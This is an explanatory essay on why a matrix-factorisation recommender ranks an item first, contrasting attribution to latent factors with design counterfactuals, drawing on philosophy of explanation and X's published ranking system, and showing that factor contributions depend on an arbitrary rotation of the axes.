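# Explaining a Recommendation: Attribution to Model Components and Counterfactual Explanation of Outcomes

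## How a matrix-based recommender chooses an item, and two ways to ask why

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon or posts on a social network. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, a family of methods that works from records of what people rated, bought or watched and needs no description of the items. Matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's interest in an item from two short lists of learned numbers, became a favourite collaborative filtering method during a competition that Netflix opened in 2006.

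When people ask why a recommender showed someone a harmful item, they can mean two different things. An engineer may want to know which parts of the model caused it to rank the item first. The person harmed, or a regulator, may want to know what the company could have built differently to prevent the harm. People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. A recommender small enough to work out by hand helps to distinguish the two questions.

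### From a table to a score

A matrix-based recommender starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds the user's rating of the item, but most cells are empty. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, describes a Netflix dataset of more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by over 480,000 customers. In that dataset, 99% of the cells are empty, because the average customer rated only 208 films. The recommender predicts the missing ratings.

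Matrix factorisation gives every user a list of numbers (a vector) and every item another list of the same length. Each position in the lists is a latent factor. An item's entry measures how far the item has that factor, and a user's entry measures how much the user goes for items that are high on it; both can be negative. To get the score for a user and an item, the system multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products:

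$$\text{score}(u,i) = p_{u1}q_{i1} + p_{u2}q_{i2} + \dots + p_{uf}q_{if}$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's vector, $q_i$ is the item's vector, and $f$ is the number of factors. The sum is the dot product of the two vectors.

With 100 factors, the lists hold about 50 million numbers, compared with roughly 8.5 billion cells in the Netflix table. This compression makes prediction possible. The same 100 numbers have to account for all of a customer's ratings, so the model can fit the ratings well only by capturing patterns that many customers share, and those patterns also apply to films the customer has never seen.

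Nobody specifies the factors in advance. Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates this with an invented table in which each video is funny, informative or both, and each user likes one quality or both. Factoring the table recovers two attributes that reproduce the ratings, but without the labels "funny" and "informative". Koren and Bell write that for real films, a factor might correspond to comedy versus drama, to the amount of action, or to nothing anyone could name.

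(Their full prediction rule has three more terms: the average of all ratings, the user's habit of rating high or low, and the item's general popularity. Only the popularity term can change the order of one user's list, since the other two are the same for every item. The example below leaves all three out.)

### Three items and one user

Take a model with two factors and a user whose vector is (2, 1). Three items are available.

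| Item | Vector | Score for this user | Harmful to this user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | yes |
| B | (2.5, 1.5) | 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 6.5 | yes |
| C | (0.5, 4) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4 = 5 | no |

The system ranks the items by score and has room for one, so it shows A. Suppose the user is recovering from an eating disorder, A and B are videos that promote extreme dieting, and C is about something else. The column on harm is for the reader and is not part of the system's data.

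### How training sets the vectors

Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until the scores lie close to what people actually did. For ratings, Koren and Bell minimise a sum of squared errors over the known cells. Without the three extra terms it is:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The first part penalises scores that differ from the recorded rating $r_{ui}$. The second part penalises large entries, which keeps the model from fitting quirks of the known ratings that would make its predictions of unknown ratings worse.

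One common procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes the known ratings one at a time and nudges the two vectors involved. Say the data recorded a 6 for this user and item A, where the model currently gives 7. The score is too high by 1, so both vectors shrink a little. With the settings that Koren and Bell used on the Netflix data (a step size of 0.005 and λ of 0.02), the user's vector moves from (2, 1) to about (1.985, 0.995), A's vector moves from (3, 1) to about (2.990, 0.995), and the score drops to 6.92. The score of B drops as well, from 6.5 to about 6.45, although no new information about B came in: the user's vector enters into every one of that user's scores. (The rest of the example keeps the original vectors.)

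Most services have few ratings but a lot of data about user behaviour. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) adapts the method to television viewing. It records a preference of 1 if the user watched any of a show and 0 otherwise, and gives each preference a confidence of 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the user watched the show, with partial viewings counted as fractions. A show the user never watched gets a confidence of 1, one watched 70% of the way through gets 29, and one watched twice gets 81. The model then fits the preferences for every user-show pair, including the zeros, with errors weighted by confidence. The zeros are needed because viewing records contain no direct evidence of dislike, and most of what people dislike is among the shows they never watched. After training, the system recommends the available items with the highest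 scores.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that watching a programme is weak evidence of liking it, since the viewer may be asleep or may have stayed on the channel after the previous programme. Even with better data on attention, the training objective would have no term for how watching affects the user. If the user in the example has repeatedly watched dieting videos to the end, training counts this as strong evidence of preference, and A's score of 7 may be an excellent prediction of what the user will watch next. A recommender can therefore cause harm even when every part of it works as its builders intended.

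### Two questions about item A

The attribution question is which parts of the model made A score highest. An answer identifies some components (parts of the model, such as its latent factors) and gives each a number, called its contribution, for its share of the score. This division of the score is called an attribution. In the example, the first factor contributes 6 of A's 7 points, which anyone with the vectors can check.

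The design question is which different design would have spared the user the harm. A design change alters how the company builds or runs the system, such as training it on whether people were later glad they had watched something, changing the ranking rule, or making some items ineligible for some users. The answer is a design counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened to the user under that change. The vectors in the table are not enough to establish this, because a different training objective would have produced different vectors, and a user who saw something else might have gone looking for dieting videos anyway. Even for the simplest remedy, removing A from the stock, we have to check the rest of the list, because B comes next and is also harmful.

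Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which kind of answer counts as an explanation. The two kinds also differ in practice, and European law already contains a similar distinction. As *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises it, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language (Article 27). It separately requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that their services create (Articles 34 and 35). Disclosing parameters is similar to answering the attribution question, though for the whole system rather than one recommendation. Mitigating a risk requires answering the design question, because a platform has to choose a change and have some reason to expect it to help.

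The same distinction arises in research on real recommenders. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, investigate which part of X's recommender favours posts from unreliable sources. They call the effect of a component on outcomes "intrinsically a counterfactual question" because it concerns what would happen to the same post under a modified recommender, and they answer it by simulating modified versions. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds a reason why reading the model would not be enough. In his view, many of the problems that people blame on "the algorithm" or on human nature arise from the interaction between the two, and people's side of that interaction lies outside the model.

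### What a large platform adds

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published more of its recommender than most platforms, so it makes a convenient case. Its system does not rank every post for every user. In the code that X released in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found four stages:

- Candidate sourcing gathers some 1,700 posts, from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't.
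- Ranking runs each candidate through a neural model that predicts 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results, then applies correction factors. By the code's default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps only 0.5625 of its score.
- Filtering, before and after ranking, removes posts that are older than 48 hours, already seen or flagged as unsafe.
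- Mixing puts the ranked posts together with advertisements and other modules.

In the documentation for a newer release, X (2026) describes a similar sequence that uses a different model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok. The model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and X says it has dropped all hand-built features. The 15 actions the model predicts include blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights.

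The predictions and the weights play different roles. A prediction is a forecast, and it can be right or wrong. A weight fixes how much a predicted reaction is worth, which Li and Gao rightly treat as the platform's own judgment. In 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5; in August 2026 it published weights that put a reply at 5.0. Consider a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, against another with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Under the 2023 weights the post likelier to draw a reply wins, by 0.32 to 0.27. Lower the reply weight to 5.0, leave the like at 0.5, and the other post wins by 0.225 to 0.15, with every forecast unchanged. (The posts are invented, and the comparison ignores all other reactions.)

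Outsiders could not have run that calculation on the 2025 release with X's real settings, because all 30 of its ranking weights default to zero and the production values were kept elsewhere. The August 2026 release supplied much of the missing information. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers and other bad actors could use them to get around those rules.

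### Why start from the factor model

Matrix factorisation alone could not run a site like X. Narayanan calls it a nonstarter for social media because Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time of its competition, whereas a large platform has billions of posts and constantly receives new ones. It is still worth studying because every part of it can be inspected. When Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline, they hit 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on a model, a list or a setting that the release does not contain. Someone who cannot explain a recommendation on X can always blame these missing pieces, or the difficulty of reading a neural network. For items A, B and C, the table above shows every number behind the choice of A, so if a complete account of the scores still leaves the design question open, the reason cannot be secrecy or complexity.

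Current systems are much larger, but they still use some of the same arithmetic. To find posts from accounts that a user does not follow, the newer X system turns the user and every post into vectors and picks the posts with the largest dot products, the same operation that gave A its 7. The final ranking score is also a sum of products, with weights and predicted probabilities in place of factors. Between these two steps is a neural network, which the small model lacks. The network can combine its inputs in ways that do not split into separate sums, so the contribution of one of its components depends far more on the method used to calculate it than the 6 points of A's first factor do.

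## What counts as an explanation of one action

### A complete record of the computation

The safest answer to "why did the system show A?" is a full record of the computation, because every line would be correct, but it would help hardly anyone who asked. For the three-item model, the record consists of six multiplications, three additions and a comparison of 7, 6.5 and 5. For one Netflix customer and a model with 100 factors, it would contain about 1.8 million multiplications, 100 for each of the 17,770 films.

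An accurate description does not necessarily explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining its development or behaviour. Similarly, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen treat transparency as transparency of something, for some audience and for some purpose, so the disclosed information has to be understandable and relevant as well as available. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* (2026) describes what full disclosure would look like without technical obstacles, and presents it as a limiting case that is almost certainly not ethically desirable.

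The record for A, B and C is short enough to read in a minute, but it still leaves out how the user's vector came to be (2, 1) and what the system would have shown if the vector had been different. Philosophers have made several proposals about what an explanation must add to a description, and these lead to different conclusions about the recommender.

### Laws and causal histories

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, when a mercury thermometer is put into hot water, the mercury column drops briefly before it rises. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass therefore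 warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, and the column drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands and the column rises.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for explaining an event. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must require general laws, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. An explanation that meets these conditions could also have been used to predict the event if someone had constructed it beforehand.

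The recommender does well by this standard. The facts are the vectors and the list of available items, the general premises are the scoring rule and the ranking rule, and A's first place follows from them. Anyone with the model can test the premises by running it. The only doubt is whether the scoring rule counts as a "law", since it holds only in one company's software and only until someone edits it. But the philosopher James Woodward (2000) allows a generalisation to explain even if it holds only within a certain domain or for a limited time, or has exceptions.

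David Lewis requires less in *Causal Explanation*, where he argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has its own causes, going back to the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. According to Lewis, people who argue over whether the tyre or the drink was "the cause" agree about the history but are picking out different parts of it, perhaps the most remarkable part or the easiest to remedy.

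The causal history of A's appearance includes the multiplications, the training run, the user's evenings of watching dieting videos and someone's decision to count watching as preference. The derivation from the vectors covers only the state of the model just before it ranked the items. Lewis calls such a derivation a cross-section of the history, and notes that it can give someone both too much information and too little. He also lists, among the ways to explain badly, answering a question the recipient didn't have and giving correct information too jumbled for the recipient to use. A printout of the derivation could have both defects for the injured user even if every line were true.

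Hempel and Lewis also disagree about how much causal information an explanation needs. Hempel compared an incomplete causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Until you find the treasure, you have only the note. Lewis replied that the treasure is scattered over the seabed by a shipwreck, so every coin is worth having even though nobody will ever find them all. By Lewis's standard, an attribution and an account of the training objective are both explanatory, though neither is the whole explanation. This seems right, but the standard is too permissive to settle which of them a given person needs.

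### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997) emphasizes patterns of counterfactual dependence, meaning how the outcome would have differed had the conditions differed. An explanatory relation must be one that people could in principle use to change the outcome, and it must remain stable while various other things change. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the values entered into the relation must be at least approximately true of the system being explained.

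The user's first entry is 2. If nothing else changes, A comes first when that entry is above 1.2 and C when it is below. At 1, A and B both score 4 and C scores 4.5. Someone who knows this can answer questions that they couldn't answer from the record of the actual computation, which doesn't cover an entry of 1.

Attributing A's score to its factors does not by itself explain the system's choice. An engineer who knows that A's 7 points consist of 6 from the first factor and 1 from the second can work out what A would score without the first factor, but what the system would then show also depends on B and C.

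Woodward's account concerns causes, and it can be applied to a running program because the computer forms the products before it adds them, and altering a product alters the total. The objection that 6 + 1 = 7 is arithmetic, and that the parts of a sum do not cause it, therefore has little force here. For readers who still think the relation is mathematical, *General Interventionist Theory* attempts to extend Woodward's account to non-causal explanations, including mathematical ones.

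A more serious limit is that the scoring rule treats the user's 2 as a number someone could set by hand, whereas in practice training sets it together with the items' vectors. The statement "below 1.2, C comes first" is true only while those vectors stay fixed, so it may not hold after retraining.

### Why A rather than what?

Tim Miller concluded from a long survey of social science that people who ask "why P?" typically mean "why P rather than Q?" and leave Q to be inferred from context, as Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues report in *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*. Miller also concluded that a good explanation is selective, leaving out most of the causes, and social, in that one person gives it to another.

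In the small model, the explanation depends heavily on the choice of Q, which philosophers call the foil. Against C, the first factor gives A a lead of 5 points and the second reduces it by 3. Against B, the first factor gives A a lead of only 1 point and the second reduces it by half a point. The user's taste for dieting videos may well explain why A beat C, but it hardly explains why A beat B, which appeals to the same taste.

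To explain why one thing happened rather than another, Lewis leaves out whatever would also have been part of the causal history of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, since it would also have helped cause a trip to Oxford.

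Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a hole in this rule. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain his choice, yet it would still pass the rule, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton looks instead for an actual difference, a cause in the one case with nothing corresponding to it in the other. A's entry of 3 on the first factor resembles the Monash invitation. It helped to put A first and would have played no part in putting B first, but B has its own invitation, an entry of 2.5. Only the gap between the two entries counts in A's favour. (Lipton leaves open how to decide in general which features correspond. In a factor model, the position in the list decides.)

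A foil also determines what to leave unchanged, namely everything it shares with the actual case, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. In Lipton's example, the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but India's failure to build up food reserves explains why it had a famine when other countries with a drought did not.

If we compare the user with another user of the same service who saw C, the service's design can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. The explanation is instead the user's history of finished dieting videos. If we compare the user with someone who has much the same history but saw C on a different service, the explanation is the difference in how the two services work. Both explanations may be true, but a company that only compares its users with each other will keep finding the cause in its users.

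People do not always state the foil. Tech Policy Press' *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* mentions a user who saw an advertisement in his feed that read, "COMING OUT? NEED HELP?" He presumably wanted to know what the platform had inferred about him, and why it had inferred that about him rather than someone else. Learning that this advertisement had outscored another would not have helped him much.

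Varasteh and colleagues sort comparative questions about recommendations into nine types. Three are for users who receive recommendations (why this item instead of that one, why this one ranks higher, why more items of this kind lately). The other six are for those who supply the items, such as musicians who want to know why one of their songs reaches more listeners than another. The nine types leave out "why is another user getting this when I'm not?" because an answer would reveal something about the other user. The omission is sensible, but it denies an individual user one of the comparisons that a regulator would want to make.

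All nine types compare outputs of a single system, but an answer can still reveal a rule that the company could change. In one invented example, a professor asks why a literature service recommends a new paper to professors and not to graduate students. The service needs five publications to build a reader's profile, and most students have fewer. Lowering the minimum is an obvious design change to try, but the explanation doesn't establish whether students would then get the paper or read it.

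Some contrastive questions have no answer. Suppose the service drew at random from all items that score above 6. Lewis holds that a chance event has a causal history like any other, so one can explain why the service showed A by citing the score that put it into the draw. Nobody can explain why it showed A rather than B, because everything before the draw would have been the same if B had come up. One can still explain why it showed A rather than C, because C scored too low to enter the draw. Hempel and Oppenheim confined their 1948 account to deterministic laws, and Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls it untenable to admit only deductive explanations when physics strongly suggests that the universe is indeterministic.

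### Mechanisms, and the best case for attribution

Another tradition explains by describing mechanisms. According to *Contrastive Explanations* (Lipton, 1991), we explain why smoking causes cancer by describing what links the two. Similarly, a recommender shows more dieting videos to people who finish them. The mechanism is that training pulls the user's vector and the videos' vectors into closer agreement, which raises the scores of similar videos. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who take trained neural networks apart to find out how they compute their outputs, look for explanations of this type.

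Such an explanation depends on what counts as a part. Hempel and Oppenheim observe that the volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. Similarly, the contributions of latent factors add up to a recommendation's score, though those of a neural network's components may not.

There is a good case that an attribution is already a full explanation. Lewis and Lipton both challenge the reader to write out a complete derivation of an ordinary event, and both expect the attempt to fail. It succeeds for A, because the contributions for all three items, together with the ranking rule, entail the outcome and would have let us predict it. They also describe the mechanism and let us infer correctly what would happen if any one of the numbers changed.

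They also leave out nothing about the design that matters to this outcome. The training objective affected the choice of A only through the vectors that training produced, so two companies with different objectives but the same vectors, ranking rule and stock would have shown the same item. Someone who then asks about the objective has moved from A's rank to the model's origins, and could keep asking about origins indefinitely.

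This argument is correct about A's rank, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to repair something. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who is given a complete law-based explanation of why. Many of the causes in that explanation also contribute to the car's normal running, so removing one may just disable the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally would be far more useful.

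The user's value of 2 on the first factor is a similarly awkward cause, because lowering it enough to displace A may also displace harmless videos that the user enjoys for the same reason. We can't tell from the present vectors which vectors a different design would have produced.

### A four-part specification

The bare question "why did the system show A?" leaves a lot unsettled. To make it answerable, the person asking has to specify four things:

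1. What they want explained. It could be A's score, its rank, the fact that this user saw it, or what happened to the user afterwards.
2. In contrast to what. The alternative could be B, C, a lower score, or a user who came to no harm.
3. What they vary. One can change the user's history, a factor, the training data or the ranking rule.
4. What they hold fixed while they vary it.

The statement "the first factor contributes 6 points" explains why A has its score rather than the score of 1 it would have without that factor. This comparison varies the first factor and holds every other learned number fixed. An answer to the design question explains why the user was harmed rather than spared. That comparison varies something like the training objective, so it cannot hold the learned numbers fixed.

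Four kinds of change come up again and again, and they differ most in what stays put:

| Change to | Example | Stays fixed | Can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Delete the dieting videos from the user's history and compute the scores again | The trained model | The user's vector and the scores |
| A component | Set the first factor to zero, so that A, B and C score 1, 1.5 and 4 | The rest of the trained model | The scores |
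| The training data | Delete some people's viewings of A and train again | The objective and the ranking rule | Every vector |
| The design | Train on whether people were later glad they had watched | The people and the videos at the outset | The vectors, what people see and what they do next |

In basic matrix factorisation, input and training data are hard to separate because the user's vector is learned from that user's history. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that computes the vector from the list of items the user has interacted with, so one can edit the list without retraining the model. Whether a change counts as one to the training data or to the design depends on who makes it and why. Deleting a few records to see what effect they had is an experiment on the data, while a policy of never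 training on such records is a design change.

The specification also separates effects on the output from effects on people. When the first factor is set to zero, the system shows C, and anyone with the model can confirm this. Whether the user is better off depends on what the user does next, which recomputing scores cannot determine.

### Three hard cases

Sometimes two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose the service gathers candidates from accounts that the user follows and also from a list of popular videos, and A arrives by both routes. If either route were closed, A would still come first. The simplest counterfactual test of causation is whether the effect would still have occurred without the cause. By that test, neither route is a cause of A being shown, which can't be right, since closing both would have kept A out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual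 Theories of Causation* reports that two decades of intense discussion have cast doubt on any analysis this simple.

The fourth part of the specification covers the case in which either the popular list or the followed account is enough to make A appear. If an engineer closes one route and leaves the other open, A still appears, so testing each route this way would lead the engineer to conclude that neither matters. A's appearance depends on each route only when the other is held closed.

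Lewis discusses a closely related case, the preempted cause, which would have produced the effect if something else had not produced it first. B is such a cause. Removing A from the stock would have changed whether the user saw A, but not whether the user saw a video promoting extreme dieting, because the user would have seen B instead.

An explanation can also be convincing and false of the model. For example, a label under A might read "because you like fitness", and a user who likes fitness might believe it. But if A still ranks first after we delete the fitness videos from the user's history and recompute the scores, the label fails Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the premises be true. They warn that a feeling of familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. We find it easy to understand that a town under long, heavy bombing lost morale, and just as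 easy to understand that it became defiant.

Barkan and colleagues complain that most research on explaining recommendations measures whether users find the explanations persuasive, clear or satisfying, and seldom whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe what the model actually computed. They test faithfulness by hiding from the model the few past items that an explanation ranks as most responsible, then measuring how far the recommended item falls. They also keep only those items and measure how much of the score remains.

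One study compared ten ways of generating explanations on three recommender models, including a form of matrix factorisation. One of the ten simply picks the past items most similar to the recommended one, giving an explanation that looks plausible whatever the model did. The study's own method did best on measures that hide or add items step by step. That method produces several candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness, so some of its lead may come from that selection. Hiding or adding items is still the right sort of test for the fitness label, because it checks a claim about the model against the model. Varasteh and colleagues likewise insist that a rationalisation made up afterwards is not a legitimate answer to "why is A ranked higher than B?"

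Finally, an explanation may be true even if the user cannot act on it. "Had your first entry been 1.1, you would have seen C" is correct, although the user has no way of changing the entry. It is still an explanation, because by "in principle" Woodward means that the relation must correctly describe what would happen if someone made the change, not that anyone can actually make it. Whether the explanation is useful depends on who receives it, since an engineer at the company could edit the entry.

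Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives a reason to be cautious about limiting explanations for users to changes that users can make. Writing about governments that use algorithms to make decisions, Pamuk grants that people benefit from learning what they would have to do to get a different result, but argues that whoever chooses which change to mention gains power over them, and that the burden of changing falls on the individual. For example, parents whom a child-protection algorithm rates as high-risk would have little choice but to follow its suggestions, whether or not these made sense to them. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system to the public, by standards that the public has set politically.

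The stakes in a video feed are usually lower, and nobody has to obey a recommender, but the burden shifts in a similar way. "You would have seen C if you had stopped watching dieting videos" may be true, faithful to the model and easy to act on, yet it leaves someone who is recovering from an eating disorder to fix the feed. A regulator, but not that user, could act on a statement about what a different ranking rule would have shown.

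## Attributing a recommendation to latent factors

A score is a sum of one product per latent factor, so an engineer can attribute it to the factors exactly. For item A, the first factor contributes 6 of the 7 points, or 86%. Each contribution also equals the factor's removal effect, which is how much the score changes when someone sets that factor to zero.

The recommendation can't be attributed to the first factor just because the two dieting videos, A and B, are both high on it and setting it to zero makes the system show C. The same model has other versions, with different factors and identical scores, and in some of them setting the first factor to zero leaves A on top.

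### The same scores from different factors

We can draw the user and the three items as arrows on graph paper, with the two factors as the axes. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle, every score stays the same, but the coordinates change, and so does each factor's contribution to a score.

Take the following rotation:

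$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 5/13 & 12/13 \\ -12/13 & 5/13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The user's new first entry is 5/13 × 2 + 12/13 × 1 = 1.69, and the new second entry is −12/13 × 2 + 5/13 × 1 = −1.46. The same rule turns A into (2.08, −2.38), B into (2.35, −1.73) and C into (3.88, 1.08). The contributions are now:

| Item | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 | Score in both |
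|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 | 3.97 | 2.53 | 6.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6.57 | −1.57 | 5 |

In the rotated version, the first factor still contributes more to A's score, but only slightly. Setting it to zero leaves A with 3.49, B with 2.53 and C with −1.57, so the system still shows A. To bring C to the top, the engineer would have to remove the smaller contributor instead.

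Both versions give the training objective the same value. For any rotation $R$, $(Rp)\cdot(Rq) = p^\top R^\top R\,q = p\cdot q$, so the prediction errors are the same. The usual penalty depends only on the lengths of the vectors, which a rotation also preserves (the squared lengths are 5 for the user and 10 for A, before and after). More ratings wouldn't change this, because the objective depends on the vectors only through their scores and lengths.

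Training doesn't break the rotational symmetry either. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of the item's vector to the user's vector, and vice versa, and shrinks both slightly. If we rotate all the starting vectors in the same way, the vectors at every later step are rotated in that way too, including those in the finished model. The model's axes are therefore arbitrary, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of starting vectors.

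The 5/13 rotation is an arbitrary choice. The first factor's contribution to A's score can be anything from about −0.04 to 7.04, depending on the angle. (The limits are (7 ± √5 × √10)/2, where √5 and √10 are the lengths of the user's and A's vectors.) One angle puts the user's vector on the first axis, and the first factor then accounts for 100% of every item's score.

Models with more factors have more of this freedom. According to *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025), it takes at least K² constraints to fix K factors, which is 10,000 for a model with 100 factors. The usual penalty supplies about half of them by ruling out every transformation of the factors except rotations and reflections, which leaves 4,950 rotation angles undetermined.

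If the one version stored on the company's server is the original, the computer does add 6 and 1, and setting the stored first factor to zero would make the system show C. This satisfies Woodward's requirement that people could in principle use the relation to change the outcome. But it is a fact about one stored file. Another training run could have produced a file that gives every user the same recommendations but for which the claim is false. Which factor is responsible therefore depends on a choice of axes that neither the ratings nor the usual training objective determines. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) correctly notes that rotation doesn't affect prediction but does matter for interpreting individual factors.

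In practice, retraining does more than rotate the model. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three kinds of matrix factorisation ten times each on five datasets, changing only the random starting values. They compared the top-10 lists from different runs using the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The averages ranged from 0.78 on a dense set of film ratings (equivalent to nearly nine shared items) to 0.05 on a sparse set of book ratings (about one). Which items were close neighbours also changed between runs, which rotation cannot explain because it does not change neighbours. So on sparse data, a factor that an engineer blamed in one run may not exist in the next, even in rotated form.

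As a remedy, Gabbolini and colleagues also propose building each vector partly from those of similar users or items. This raised the index to 0.95 for two of the three methods on the film ratings, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 in the worst case on the books. Even if the list were perfectly repeatable, the rotation of the factors would still be undetermined.

### Ways to fix the axes

Psychologists have argued about rotation since the 1930s, when they began using factor analysis to look for a few abilities behind many test scores. The standard objection is that if every rotation fits equally well, individual factors cannot mean anything. The best reply, from Rohe and Zeng (2020) in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, is that this objection assumes normally distributed factors. A cloud of points with independent, normally distributed coordinates looks the same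 from every angle. If the coordinates are independent but not normally distributed, the cloud's shape can reveal the axes.

For example, if most people have no interest in dieting videos, most have none in chess videos, and a few care a lot about one or the other, the points form streaks along two directions. Varimax, a method from 1958, picks the rotation that makes the squared entries on each factor vary as much as possible, which lines the axes up with the streaks. Rohe and Zeng prove that under certain conditions this recovers the factors that generated the data. The main condition is that the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Any factor that is zero for more than five-sixths of cases has tails this heavy. Rohe and Zeng find such streaks in a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and the words in them.

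This weakens the conclusion about responsibility, since the data can sometimes single out a rotation even though the training objective doesn't. A company could rotate its vectors this way after training, and another team with the same data should then get much the same attribution. But independence is a strong assumption about taste, because people who like dieting videos may well like fitness videos too. Rotating the vectors also doesn't change which items the recommender shows, so Varimax can describe people's tastes better without revealing anything more about how the model ranks items.

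Another approach is to constrain the factors during training. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries, which rules out the rotated version above. It works rather well in the small example, where the arrows for A and C limit rotation to about 18 degrees one way and 7 degrees the other. Within that range, the first factor's contribution to A stays between 5.3 and 7, and removing that factor always brings C to the top. If one item lay on each axis, no rotation would be possible.

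Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, reasons similarly that the vectors should be close to unique when the ratings push them against the boundaries. He proves this for a special case of a stricter model, in which each user's entries are probabilities that sum to 1. He also warns that non-negativity alone permits stretching. We can multiply every user's first entry by 10 and divide every item's first entry by 10 without changing any score. The user in the example becomes (20, 1) and seems to care almost only about the first factor. Stretching leaves the contributions unchanged, though, because 20 × 0.3 is still 6.

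Constraints can also have drawbacks. In *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that constraints may make recommendations less accurate, and that non-negativity does not provide an explicit interpretation. Accuracy does not have to suffer, since Stark's model matched a standard factorisation method at picking top items. It is harder to avoid the lack of an interpretation, because a factor with a fixed axis still has no name.

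Prototype models use reference points instead of axes. *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (2024) describes one called ProtoMF, which learns a set of typical users and a set of typical items, and represents each user and item by its similarity to these prototypes. Extra terms in the training objective pull each prototype towards its most similar user or item, and each user or item towards its most similar prototype. Rotating the prototypes together with the user and item vectors leaves the similarities unchanged, so an attribution to prototypes stays the same even though an attribution to factors would change. An engineer can also look up which real videos lie closest to a prototype.

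A later version, *UIPC-MF* (Pan and Soo, 2023), learns a weight for each pairing of a user prototype with an item prototype. Pan and Soo report better accuracy than other prototype models on three datasets, but this doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes instead of ordinary factorisation. The prototypes are learned during training, so a different run could produce different ones.

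Some "explainable" factor models leave the factors arbitrary. *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Abdollahi, 2016) adds a penalty on the distance between a user's vector and the vectors of items that similar users have rated. Rotation preserves distances, so the factors are as arbitrary as they were without the penalty. The model's explanations take the form "people like you rated this" and don't mention factors.

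### Describing factors in words

A user who learns that factor 1 contributed 6 points has learned almost nothing, even if the axes are fixed. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, try to translate factors into properties of films that people recognise. Their method, Latent Factor Interpretation, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary factor model. They used the MovieLens 20M dataset, which has about 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users.
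2. Collect readable attributes of each film, such as its genre, director and keywords, from the film database IMDB and from DBTropes, a catalogue of plot devices.
3. For each latent factor, train a separate predictor that estimates a film's value on that factor from its attributes.
4. Replace the films' real factor values with these estimates and leave the users' vectors alone. The result is a "shadow model", which predicts ratings from readable attributes.
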